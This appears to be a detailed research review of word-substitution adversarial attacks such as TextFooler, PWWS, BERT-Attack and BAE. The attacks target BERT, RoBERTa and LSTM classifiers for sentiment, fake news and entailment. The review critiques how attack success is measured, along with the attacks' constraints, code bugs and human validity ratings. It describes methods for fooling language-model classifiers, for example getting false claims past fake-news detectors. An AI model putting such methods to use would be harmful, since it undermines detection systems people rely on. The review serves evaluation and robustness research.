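In sentiment classification, a replacement can keep a word's meaning but lose its tone. Mozes and colleagues quote a review that calls a film "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy". PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and RoBERTa's prediction changed from positive with 99.9% confidence to negative with 56.3% confidence. WordNet lists these replacements as synonyms, but "impertinent" is a criticism and "odoriferous" is not a serious compliment. A reader could reasonably find the altered review less favourable, even though "playful romantic comedy" still sounds like praise.

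One of Jin and colleagues' subtler examples is a negative film review whose characters, "cast in impossibly contrived situations", are "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". The review still made the same complaint, but the LSTM no longer classified it as negative. The model had probably learned to associate "contrived", but not "engineered", with bad reviews.

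Attacks on sentiment classifiers seem to work about equally well in both directions. In *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, attacks with ten candidate substitutes per word and at most 20% of the words changed caused 85.8% of positive IMDB reviews to be classified as negative and 82.8% of negative ones as positive. With 20 candidates, the figures were 94.2% and 95.9%. The paper suggests that film reviews are easy to attack because positive and negative opinions use clearly different words.

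Some of these substitutions are very poor. Ordinary GloVe embeddings place "plot" near "assassination", so the attack changed "terrible acting, terrible plot" to "unspeakable directing, unspeakable assassination". The model then classified the review as positive with 90% confidence, although no reader would consider it positive.

### Fake news

TextFooler made real articles look fake much more easily than the reverse. Jin and colleagues give no separate figures for the two directions, but their totals limit the size of the gap. BERT classified 978 of the 1,000 articles correctly before the attack and 193 after it. If half of the articles were fake, BERT recognised about 490 of those before the attack and at most 193 after it. TextFooler must then have made BERT classify at least 60% of those 490 as real.

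*To Transfer or Not to Transfer* reports both directions for an LSTM, with at most 20% of the words changed. Some of the classifiers were trained with dropout, which makes a network rely less on any one unit.

| Training | Candidates per word | Real to fake | Fake to real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without dropout | 10 | 83.5% | 56.2% |
| Without dropout | 20 | 89.3% | 70.5% |
| With dropout | 10 | 72.6% | 60.9% |
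| With dropout | 20 | 75.7% | 78.1% |

According to the paper, the classifier treats more words as signs of fake news than of real news, so an attacker has more words to choose from when making an article look fake. For instance, "Wikileaks" counted towards fake and "Obama" towards real. This explanation fits the first three rows, but the gap disappears in the last row, so the asymmetry also depends on how the classifier was trained and how many candidates the attacker can use.

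TextFooler can easily make a classifier label a short false claim as real. Koenders, Schneider and colleagues (2021) attacked about 40 false statements in *How Vulnerable Are Automatic Fake News Detection Methods to Adversarial Attacks?* TextFooler got 92.5% of them past a RoBERTa classifier, 85% past BERTweet (a similar model pretrained on tweets) and 66% past a classifier built on Flair embeddings. These figures include statements that the classifier had wrong before the attack. Without those, the attack success rates were 95%, 100% and 92%. The sample is small, but the results are very different from those on whole articles. A single sentence gives a classifier far fewer clues than an article of 885 words.

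An article's length can be one of the clues. The BERT classifier in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* learned to use it because 72% of the real training articles filled BERT's limit of 512 word fragments, while only 45% of the fake ones did. TextFooler swaps one word for another, so an article's length stays almost the same. If Jin and colleagues' classifiers learned a similar cue from their own articles, that would help explain why they held up best on this task.

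### Entailment

On SNLI, an entailment dataset that pairs each premise with a hypothesis, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0%. This is the lowest after-attack accuracy that Jin and colleagues report for BERT on any task. Even random replacements lowered its accuracy by about 30 percentage points on SNLI, compared with 13 on AG's News.

Some of the drop in accuracy occurs because TextFooler's substitutions change the correct answer. For example, changing "a kid is running" to "a girl is running" changes the correct answer from entailment to neutral, because "girl" is narrower than "kid". A broader word, as in "a person is running", would preserve the entailment.

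In the premise, the rule is reversed. A premise that a girl in a red hat is running entails that a kid is running, but a premise that a person in a red hat is running does not. An attack on entailment would therefore have to check whether each replacement is broader or narrower than the original word and which sentence it is in. Cosine similarity can't show which word is broader, because "girl" is exactly as similar to "kid" as "kid" is to "girl".

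Human judges labelled 15% of the altered SNLI sentences differently. If these were all cases like "kid" and "girl", and the rate held for all 854 successful attacks, about 130 of the attacks would not be adversarial examples, and more than 700 would still be real errors.

Two of Jin and colleagues' examples do look like real errors, because BERT changed its answer when the correct answer stayed the same. In one, the premise describes two boys in blue soccer uniforms, and the hypothesis is "The boys are in band uniforms". TextFooler changed "uniforms" to "garment", which is clumsy but still contradicts the premise. In the other, the premise describes a child with wet hair holding a beach ball, and TextFooler changed the hypothesis from "The child is at the beach" to "The youngster is at the shore". The premise neither confirms nor rules out either version.

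In both examples, TextFooler replaced words that the hypothesis shared with the premise ("uniforms" in the first, "child" and "beach" in the second). BERT may have been relying on these repeated words to connect the two sentences. That would help explain why one or two replacements are usually enough, though two examples can't establish it.

TextFooler's success also depends on which sentence it can change. In tests reported in *SemAttack*, it fooled BERT 73.2% of the time when it changed only the hypothesis and 61.3% when it changed only the premise. Against an LSTM, the rates were 52.9% and 19.1%. Premises average 13 words and often include details that have no bearing on the answer, such as the colour of a hat. Hypotheses average seven words, most of which affect the answer.

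The table compares the tasks using Jin and colleagues' figures for BERT. The last column also draws on the other studies, and its entry for topic is only a likely pattern.

| Task | Accuracy before and after | Words changed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic (AG's News) | 94.2% → 12.5% | 22.0% | The text loses the words typical of its topic and moves to a related one, such as from Science/Technology to Business |
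| Sentiment, long reviews (IMDB) | 90.9% → 13.6% | 6.1% | A few opinion words lose their tone and the verdict flips, in either direction |
| Sentiment, single sentences (MR) | 86.0% → 11.5% | 16.7% | The same, often with only one or two opinion words in the sentence |
| Fake news | 97.8% → 19.3% | 11.7% | A real article gets the label "fake" |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 89.4% → 4.0% | 18.5% | The classifier misses the link between synonyms in the two sentences, or the replacement changes the correct answer |

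## How attack success is measured

TextFooler counts an attack as successful if the altered text passes its checks and the classifier labels it wrongly, so the success rate depends on how strict those checks are. It records a success even when a replacement changes the correct answer, as replacing "kid" with "girl" can in an entailment pair.

Morris and colleagues set out what the checks should cover. For a classifier F, an original text x and an altered text x′, they call an attack successful if

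G(F, x′) is true and C₁(x, x′), …, Cₙ(x, x′) are all true.

G is the attacker's goal, such as any wrong label, and each C is a constraint. The constraints fall into four kinds, each illustrated with a bad rewriting of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" The last column of the table shows replacements that TextFooler made in film reviews.

| Constraint | Violation in the Shakespeare line | Violation by TextFooler |
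|---|---|---|
| Meaning | "a winter's day" | "romantic ride" → "sappy motorbike" |
| Grammar | "Shall I compares thee" | "A grating, emaciated flick" → "A grates, lanky flick" |
| Overlap (few changed characters) | "conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day" | – |
| Non-suspicion | "Am I gonna compare thee" | "Great character interaction" → "Gargantuan character interaction" |

An attacker may not need to meet all four criteria. Someone disguising a plagiarised essay needs good grammar. Someone sharing a pirated book doesn't have to avoid making readers suspicious, because they already know the file has been tampered with and don't mind.

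### Testing TextFooler's output

Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on IMDB, Yelp and MR and took 100 successful examples from each dataset. Ten paid online workers saw each altered text next to its original, with the differences highlighted, and rated how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 is "agree", TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the attack by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70.

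Jin and colleagues' judges had been much more favorable, with an average score of 0.91 out of 1 on the MR movie-review dataset, but they rated how similar the original and altered sentences were. Morris and colleagues argue that people will call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed.

The new ratings have weaknesses too. On average, only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer. The survey also had no easy test questions to catch careless workers, whose random answers would pull the average towards 3. But workers later rated texts from a stricter attack about 4, so they weren't simply guessing.

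Morris and colleagues measured grammaticality with LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker. For 50% of TextFooler's examples, it found more errors in the altered text than in the original. Many were errors people seldom make. For example, across 3,115 texts altered by the two attacks, uses of "a" or "an" before a plural noun rose from 20 to 294.

In a test for suspicion, workers saw a mix of original and altered MR sentences and judged which ones a computer had altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They wrongly flagged 19% of the originals and missed 43% of the altered sentences, even though many of TextFooler's replacements look absurd beside the original.

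### TFAdjusted

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search but applies stricter checks, with thresholds based on human judgements. Workers first rated whether one word could replace another without changing a sentence's meaning, which led to a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between words. Workers then rated texts generated at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, and at 0.98 they agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. The 0.98 threshold applies to scores from a BERT model fine-tuned to judge similarity, so it isn't comparable with thresholds for USE. TFAdjusted also rejects any replacement that adds an error according to LanguageTool.

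TFAdjusted produced better texts than TextFooler. The average rating for preserving meaning rose from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB, from 3.05 to 3.94 on Yelp and from 3.37 to 4.18 on MR, and workers' accuracy at spotting altered sentences fell to 58.8%. But the attack now seldom succeeded. The table gives success rates against BERT in per cent, and its last three columns give the rates after Morris and colleagues removed one of TFAdjusted's checks.

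| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | No grammar check | No sentence threshold | No word threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0 | 13.9 | 15.0 | 45.0 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 22.9 | 74.6 |
| MR | 86.6 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 31.2 | 69.8 |
| MultiNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 | 15.4 | 44.4 | 82.7 |

The word threshold accounts for most of the drop in attack success. Without it, the attack on IMDB succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler, even though every replacement still had to pass the 0.98 sentence check.

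The grammar check made little difference to the success rate. The paper reports that TFAdjusted added no grammatical errors, but this follows from the design, since LanguageTool both filtered the texts and counted the errors. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that the checker misses most wrong verb forms. One successful TFAdjusted attack changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", leaving a sentence that is grammatical but slightly odd.

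Morris and colleagues conclude that BERT is fairly robust to attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. The low success rates don't fully establish this, because Berger and colleagues found that at a threshold of 0.9 the embeddings provide fewer than one candidate per word on average. A person with a good thesaurus could probably find replacements that the embeddings miss.

The thresholds also exclude some acceptable replacements. In a random sample of ten attacks on MR, TextFooler succeeded nine times and TFAdjusted once. Several of the eight lost successes were rightly excluded, such as one that changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". But another changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which switched BERT's prediction from negative with 99.1% confidence to positive with 86.6% confidence. Most readers would accept that as a fair adversarial example. Hauser and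 colleagues also object that thresholds set where people agree on average discard the valid replacements below them.

### Search methods and constraints

An attack's success rate also depends on its search method, the procedure for deciding which words to replace and with what. TextFooler's search is greedy, meaning that it keeps the best replacement at each step and never goes back. The attack of Alzantot and colleagues uses an evolutionary, or genetic, search. To separate the effect of the search from that of the constraints, Morris and colleagues ran both searches under each set of constraints, on 1,000 MR sentences with BERT as the target:

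| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted | Greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search did better under both sets of constraints, so TextFooler's higher success rate in Jin and colleagues' comparison came from its looser constraints. However, the two searches differed by at most four percentage points, while changing the constraints changed the success rate by more than 80 points. Four points is also within the variation between runs, since the same paper reports TextFooler's success rate on MR as 86.6% in one table and 91.1% in another.

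Yoo and colleagues compared more search methods under identical constraints. Beam search tries every replacement for every word, keeps the best few versions of the text (eight in the widest setting) and repeats the process on each of them. Particle swarm optimisation maintains a population of altered texts and mixes each one with the best versions found so far. These are the results against BERT with candidates from WordNet:

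| Search | Yelp: success | Yelp: queries | MR: success | MR: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 54.3% | 238 | 54.0% | 40 |
| Genetic | 62.1% | 8,257 | 65.6% | 1,063 |
| Beam, width 8 | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

Query counts are averages per successful attack. The number of queries beam search needs grows with the square of the text's length, so it is practical for a sentence but takes many queries for a long review. The best search method therefore depends on how many queries the attacker can make. On Yelp and MR, Yoo and colleagues found that TextFooler's search did best when they allowed only a few queries per text, but beam search overtook it as they raised the limit.

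The quality of altered texts was compared only on texts that every search had attacked successfully, because an attack that succeeds only on easy texts will seem to need few changes. On Yelp reviews, with replacement words drawn from the counter-fitted embeddings, beam search changed 3.2% of the words and TextFooler's search changed 6.9%. A search that finds better replacements can therefore change fewer words under the same constraints.

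The constraints can even reverse the ranking of two searches. Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack*, ran eight published attacks under three sets of constraints: their own, a strict standard set and a loose one. The strict set takes at most 20 candidates per word from HowNet and requires the altered text to score at least 0.95 on BERTScore, a similarity measure that compares two texts word by word using BERT's vectors. The loose set takes 20 candidates from RoBERTa and has no constraints at all. On AG's News, with BERT as the target, the success rates included:

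| Attack | Strict | Its own constraints | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 8.3% | 50.6% | 85.2% |
| Genetic (Alzantot and colleagues) | 14.8% | 26.0% | 37.2% |
| Particle swarm | 25.6% | 56.8% | 94.0% |

The genetic attack beat TextFooler under the strict set but did far worse under the loose one. However, Zhan and colleagues cut both its population and its number of rounds to 10 to save time, where the original used up to 60 and 20. It might have kept its lead with the original settings.

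New evolutionary attacks still have the same comparison problem. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) introduced GAversary, a genetic search that picks words at random and takes candidate replacements from the counter-fitted embeddings based on the four words on either side. The paper compared it with two earlier attacks, BAE and A2T. The table shows the results against BERT.

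| | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR: accuracy, originally 84.2% | 36.5% | 59.8% | 19.5% |
| MR: words changed | 13.7% | 12.0% | 20.7% |
| MR: queries | 63 | 18 | 133 |
| AG's News: accuracy, originally 95.1% | 81.6% | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| AG's News: words changed | 7.3% | 7.7% | 12.3% |
| AG's News: queries | 123 | 27 | 218 |

GAversary did the most damage, but it doesn't constrain part of speech or similarity. BAE and A2T check both, so the table can't show whether GAversary's genetic search is better than their search methods. Testing that would require running the genetic search under BAE's constraints.

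Singh and colleagues say that GAversary's changes are usually subtler than those of the other attacks, but they give only examples, with no ratings by human judges. One example changes "Congress" to "Senate". Another reads "cascade over per screen effortlessly", where "per" has apparently replaced "the", even though the paper lists "the" among the stop words that GAversary leaves alone. The paper also gives the population size as 60 in the text and 20 in a table, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to check the code.

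### How implementation details change the score

Three teams measured TextFooler's success rate against BERT on AG's News at between 79.5% and 86.7%, but Zhan and colleagues measured only 50.6%. Each team fine-tuned or chose its own BERT classifier and sampled its own news items. These differences could explain a gap of a few percentage points but are unlikely to explain one of about 30. The main settings Zhan and colleagues list are the same as those in the released code, so the cause of their low figure is unclear.

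TextFooler's thresholds are a likely source of confusion. The paper gives a minimum word similarity of 0.7, but comments in TextAttack's version of the attack put the value in the released code at 0.5. Sources also disagree about the attack of Alzantot and colleagues. Morris and colleagues give its minimum word similarity as 0.75, while Zhan and colleagues give 0.5. They may be using different measures. For vectors of length 1, distance and cosine similarity are related by

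|u − v|² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v),

so a maximum squared distance of 0.5 is the same as a minimum cosine similarity of 0.75. If a paper says only that the threshold is 0.5, a reader who takes it for a cosine could end up with a much looser attack.

The released code also contains a mistake in the USE check. It measures angular similarity, which should be

1 − θ/π,

where θ is the angle between the two sentence vectors in radians. A minimum of 0.5 would then allow any angle up to 90 degrees, or a cosine similarity of 0, which would rule out almost nothing. But the code forgets to divide by π and requires 1 − θ ≥ 0.5. The largest angle it allows is therefore 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.878. The mistake made the attack stricter than its stated threshold implies.

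TextAttack's version of the USE similarity check compares only a 15-word window around the replacement and skips shorter texts entirely. SNLI hypotheses average about seven or eight words, so most are never checked. If Jin and colleagues' experiments worked the same way, this would be a simpler explanation than theirs for why removing the check made almost no difference on SNLI. If Lepekhin and Sharoff kept the window in their genre experiments, the length of their texts can't be the reason the USE threshold hardly mattered, because the check would have compared only 15 words at a time.

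In both the paper's pseudocode and the released code, the similarity check compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original. Each step can turn the sentence vector by up to 0.5 radians, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.878, and still pass. Two such steps in the same direction could reduce the similarity to the original to 0.54, and three could reduce it to 0.07. Real replacements won't all push in the same direction, but the drift seems to be substantial. In Jin and colleagues' results, altered AG's News items had an average USE similarity of only 0.57 to their originals.

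Hauser and colleagues changed the check so that it always compared the new version with the original, then tried stricter thresholds. The table gives the success rates against BERT.

| Minimum word similarity | USE check | AG's News | Yelp (short reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88, against the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.88, against the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
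| 0.7 | 0.85, against the original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90, against the original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90, against the original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

On AG's News, the USE check as implemented lowered the success rate by less than four points. When the check compared each candidate with the original text, at the same threshold, it lowered the rate by 64 points. The paper describes the comparison with the original text (third row), but its published results are much closer to those of the check as implemented (second row).

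Like TFAdjusted, the last two rows show low success rates under strict thresholds, although Hauser and colleagues chose milder values than Morris and colleagues. But a replacement can pass a similarity threshold and still change the meaning. Chiang and Lee found that neither word nor sentence similarity reliably excludes such replacements.

### What to report

Some recent work reports two success rates, one before and one after a separate test of whether the altered text is valid. Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEval*, did this for attacks on fact-checking models, in which a language model rewrites a whole false claim. One of their examples is the false claim that the film *Reign Over Me* came out in 2010. A rewriter changed the date to 2007, which is correct, and the fact-checker stopped rejecting the claim. The usual success rate counts this as a successful attack. Theirs is

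valid success rate = (1/N) Σ wrongᵢ × validᵢ,

where N is the number of claims the fact-checker had right before the attack, wrongᵢ is 1 if it gets the rewritten claim wrong, and validᵢ is 1 if the rewrite still makes the original false claim. In the worst case, the success rate fell from 78.40% to 0.27%. That attack worked by leaving out or weakening facts, which word substitution does less readily, so the gap for TextFooler should be smaller.

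*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also reports the share of successes that its validity test rejects. Its attack alters a question to make a small language model answer falsely, and the test requires the altered and original questions to entail each other. At cosine thresholds between 0.75 and 0.95, nearly every attack seemed to succeed, but the test rejected most of them. The best final success rates were 20.0% for one model and 16.7% for the other, at a threshold of 0.99.

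Automatic validity tests make mistakes too. Cen and colleagues' test agreed with human judgements on 87.5% of 400 rewrites. It splits each claim into single facts and checks whether each fact survives. A version that judged the whole rewrite at once agreed only 69.5% of the time, mostly because it accepted too many invalid rewrites. This is a reason for caution about *LBA* (2026), which uses GPT-4o to label the altered texts and reports how often its answer matches the correct label. A label can also stay the same when the meaning has changed, as when a news report gets a different date.

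*LBA* reports more than most attack papers, including the increase in grammatical errors and the perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to a language model. Reporting several such measures is useful because they can move in opposite directions. Zhan and colleagues found that requiring each substitute to have the same part of speech as the original word lowered the perplexity of the altered texts but slightly increased the number of grammatical errors. They criticise earlier papers for leaving out settings, comparing attacks under different constraints and reporting only some of the drawbacks.

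A usable report of an attack's success would state:

- **The texts.** How many the attack tried, how many the classifier had right beforehand, and what the researchers left out. *PivotAttack*, for example, excludes texts that a language model refused to classify.
- **The constraints.** Where the candidates come from and how many there are per word, each threshold with its measure, the size of any window, and whether the check compares with the original or the previous version. A link to the exact code is safer than a description.
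- **The cost.** The average number of queries, any limit on them, and whether the average includes failed attacks.
- **Validity.** The success rate before and after people have judged a sample of the altered texts, with the wording of the question they answered.
- **Comparisons.** Results for rival attacks under the same constraints and query limit, with the quality of the altered texts measured on those that every attack managed to change.
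- **Variation.** Results from several runs, since small differences between attacks may not survive a second one.

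## Whether the replacement words preserve meaning

Hauser and colleagues and Chiang and Lee both concluded that most of the replacement words don't preserve meaning. Hauser and colleagues showed the words to paid workers, while Chiang and Lee compared them with a dictionary. Besides TextFooler, they studied three attacks that find candidate words in other ways.

### PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE

PWWS takes its candidates from WordNet, the database of English synonyms. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, designed it to choose a replacement for every word before it decides which word to replace first. For each word w of a text X, it tries all the candidates and picks the one that most lowers the score of the correct label Y. Call that fall ΔP*(w). It also measures the word's saliency, the fall in the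 score when a marker for an unknown word takes its place:

S(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X with w unknown).

PWWS then replaces words in descending order of

H(w) = [exp S(w) / Σ_v exp S(v)] × ΔP*(w),

where the sum runs over all the words of the text, and stops when the prediction changes.

Suppose one word has a saliency of 0.40 and its best synonym lowers the score by 0.10, while another has a saliency of 0.10 and a synonym that lowers the score by 0.20. The denominator is the same for both, so we can just compare exp(0.40) × 0.10 = 0.149 with exp(0.10) × 0.20 = 0.221. PWWS therefore starts with the second word, while TextFooler would start with the first. Saliency has a limited influence on the order because two saliencies in the same text can differ by at most 1, which means one word's weight is at most e (about 2.7) times another's.

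PWWS also replaces names, with no requirement that the facts stay the same. It picks the most frequent name of the same type (a place for a place, for example) that never occurs in texts of the correct class. This rule presumably explains why the attack put a 7 into a film reviewer's score of "1/10", a single change that switched the classifier's output from negative to positive.

BERT-Attack and BAE use BERT to propose candidates because it was pretrained to predict words from their context. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives BERT the whole sentence unmasked and takes the words it rates most likely at each position. The original word stays visible because, if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", the context would not favor "cat" over "dog". Without masking, one pass through BERT also supplies the candidates for every word. For sentiment tasks, the attack uses a dictionary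 to remove antonyms.

Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, mask the word before choosing a replacement. They note that this can change the meaning. In "the food was good", for example, "bad" fits the gap as well as "good" does. They rely on a part-of-speech check and the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) to exclude such candidates. BAE can also insert new words, but the comparisons below use the version that only replaces existing ones.

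The table gives the main settings Hauser and colleagues used for the attacks. Garg and Ramakrishnan used a lower USE threshold of 0.8 in their own experiments.

| Attack | Candidates for each word | Main constraints |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings | Word similarity of at least 0.5, USE similarity of at least 0.878, part of speech |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | None |
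| BERT-Attack | BERT's 48 likeliest words, original word visible | USE similarity of at least 0.2, at most 40% of words changed |
| BAE | BERT's 50 likeliest words, original word masked | USE similarity of at least 0.936, part of speech |

The developers of all three attacks reported fairly good results from small groups of human judges. For PWWS, six workers identified the correct sentiment of 93% of altered film reviews in one test and 88% in another, compared with 98% and 93% of the originals. Three judges labelled 85% of BERT-Attack's film reviews correctly, compared with 91% of the originals. But on MultiNLI, the varied entailment dataset, their accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. Li and colleagues say that altering words shared by the two sentences makes the task harder for people. Some replacements may also have changed the correct answer, since Li and colleagues acknowledge that BERT's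 candidates are sometimes antonyms or unrelated words.

Garg and Ramakrishnan compared BAE with TextFooler on three datasets. Their judges gave the correct sentiment for 84–85% of BAE's texts and 79–83% of TextFooler's. On one dataset, the judges rated BAE's texts 3.91 out of 5 for naturalness and TextFooler's 3.17.

### How people rated single replacements

Hauser and colleagues reached a very different conclusion by asking about one replacement at a time. For each attack on BERT, they sampled 200 replacements. Ten workers saw each of the first 100 as a pair of words without context, and five workers saw each of the other 100 inside an 11-word excerpt with the changed word highlighted. The workers rated their agreement that the change preserves the meaning from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), where 5 means "somewhat agree".

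| Attack | Average, words alone | Above 5, words alone | Average, in context | Above 5, in context | Above 6, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 22% | 3.47 | 24% | 12% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 21% | 2.70 | 13% | 6% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 4% | 2.55 | 7% | 3% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 0% | 1.85 | 3% | 2% |

TextFooler's replacements got the best ratings, but only 24% of them scored above "somewhat agree" in context. PWWS was rated almost as high as TextFooler when the workers saw the words alone, but much lower when they saw the sentence. Its WordNet synonyms are often related to the original word through a meaning that the word doesn't have in that sentence. BAE got the worst ratings, although it had the strictest USE threshold.

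Like Morris and colleagues, Hauser and colleagues think that earlier judges were more favourable because they had compared whole texts.

The researchers' own method is probably too strict. A replacement had to average above 5, and one careless or unusually strict worker can prevent that. For example, four answers of "agree" and one of "strongly disagree" average exactly 5. Careless or confused answers were common in a trial run, where many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning. The researchers then clarified the instructions and added test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch" to the task without context. For the task with context, they instead rejected anyone who rated five excerpts in under a minute.

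### From single words to whole texts

Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every replacement in the text is. If a share q of replacements is valid and each one is independent of the others, a text with i replacements is valid with probability qⁱ. For TextFooler, with q = 0.24, that gives:

- one replacement: 0.24
- two replacements: 0.24² = 0.058
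- three replacements: 0.24³ = 0.014

To get the share of valid attacks, they averaged these probabilities over the number of words that the attacks changed:

P(valid) = Σᵢ p(i) qⁱ,

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that changed i words. The result was about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. This is the basis for their conclusion that 96–99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning.

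The TextFooler figure can be checked with a rough calculation. One or two replacements were enough for 11% of its altered news items. Even if all of those had needed only one, the valid share would be at most 0.11 × 0.24 + 0.89 × 0.014, or 3.9%. For the short Yelp reviews, where one or two replacements were enough for 26% of the altered items, the same calculation gives at most 7.3%.

Hauser and colleagues acknowledge, though, that independence is a doubtful assumption. Some texts contain many words with good synonyms, and others contain very few. Suppose that 80% of replacements are valid in a fifth of the texts and 10% in the rest. The overall rate is still 24%, but the chance that three replacements in a text are all valid is 0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.1³, or about 10%, seven times the estimate under independence.

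Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate is, if anything, too generous. When several replacements would change the label, every attack except PWWS picks the one that leaves the text most similar to the original. The last replacement is therefore generally more likely to preserve meaning than the earlier ones, and unequal probabilities have a smaller product than equal ones with the same average (0.40 × 0.08 is 0.032, while 0.24 × 0.24 is 0.058). Hauser and colleagues also expect people to be less willing to accept several changes in one sentence, even if each would be acceptable alone.

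But when an attack changes only one word, that word is also the last one replaced, so these texts should be better than average. They also make up most of the valid texts. If every text with one or two replacements were valid and the rest followed the formula, about 12% of the news items and 27% of the reviews would be valid. Sampling adds some uncertainty too, since 24 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 32%. The 96% figure is therefore less certain than the general conclusion that TextFooler usually changes the meaning of a text somewhere.

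### How many replacements are synonyms

Chiang and Lee looked for the cause in the lists of candidate replacements. They began with 4,140 AG's News items that PWWS had altered to fool BERT. They used an automatic tool to identify the sense in which each of the 26,600 replaced words was used, then checked whether the replacement was a WordNet synonym for that sense. Only 20.2% were, though a table in the paper's appendix gives 16.2%. Another 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense, and 3.8% were other forms of the original word or words derived from it.

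In one of these items, a scientist analyses the blood of Viktor Yushchenko, a Ukrainian presidential candidate who had been poisoned. PWWS changed "blood" to "lineage". The two are synonyms when "blood" means ancestry, but here it means the fluid being tested for dioxin. The same attack changed "around the world" to "around the cosmos".

The 20.2% figure depends on how well the tool identifies the right sense, which is hard to do. WordNet also draws fine distinctions between senses, so a synonym for a closely related sense may sometimes be acceptable. But the figure agrees reasonably well with the workers' ratings, in which 13% of PWWS's replacements scored above 5 in context.

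For the other attacks, Chiang and Lee collected 30 candidates for each word that TextFooler had replaced in AG's News. The table shows how many of the 30 fell into each category on average.

| Source of candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Form of the same word | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings (TextFooler) | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
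| BERT, original word visible (BERT-Attack) | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |
| BERT, original word masked (BAE) | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |

(Chiang and Lee assign the two BERT methods to the wrong attacks, which the table corrects.)

Fewer than one in a hundred of the candidates drawn from the embeddings is a synonym for the word in the sense used in the text. For "team" in the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight", the candidates include "squad" and "group", but also "appliance", "chore" and "computers". TextFooler replaced "team" with "remit", and later in the same item it changed "manned rocket" to "desolate bomb".

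Replacements classed as "other" can still be acceptable, however. Of the replacements TextFooler made in its attack on BERT, 0.8% were synonyms for the right sense, 3.3% were synonyms for another sense and 5.0% were forms of the same word. Even if all of these were acceptable, they would add up to only 9%, whereas Hauser and colleagues' workers accepted 24%. The workers must have accepted many replacements that WordNet doesn't list as synonyms, such as near-synonyms and broader terms. The dictionary test is too strict for TextFooler, though the workers still rejected most of its replacements.

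### Why the checks don't remove the bad candidates

TextFooler starts with a poor list of candidate words, and its constraints hardly improve the mix. Synonyms for the right sense made up 0.7% of the candidates and 0.8% of the final replacements, and "other" words made up 91% of both. The attack also counteracts its constraints by choosing whichever surviving candidate most disrupts the classifier.

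Chiang and Lee tested how well the cosine similarity between word vectors separates synonyms for the right sense from other kinds of replacement. They measured this by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect test and about 0.5 for a random one. Similarity separated these synonyms very well from antonyms (0.980) and well from random words (0.900 for common words and 0.919 for rare ones), but poorly from synonyms for the wrong sense (0.627), because each word has a single vector for all its senses.

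The similarity score did worse than chance (0.433) at telling synonyms from other forms of the same word, because "market" is closer to "marketed" than to most of its synonyms. A higher threshold therefore favours changes of word form, which usually break the grammar. This happened with TFAdjusted, the stricter version of TextFooler. In its attack on BERT, 43% of the replacements were forms of the same word and only 4% were synonyms for the right sense. One altered news item contains the phrase "world oil marketed".

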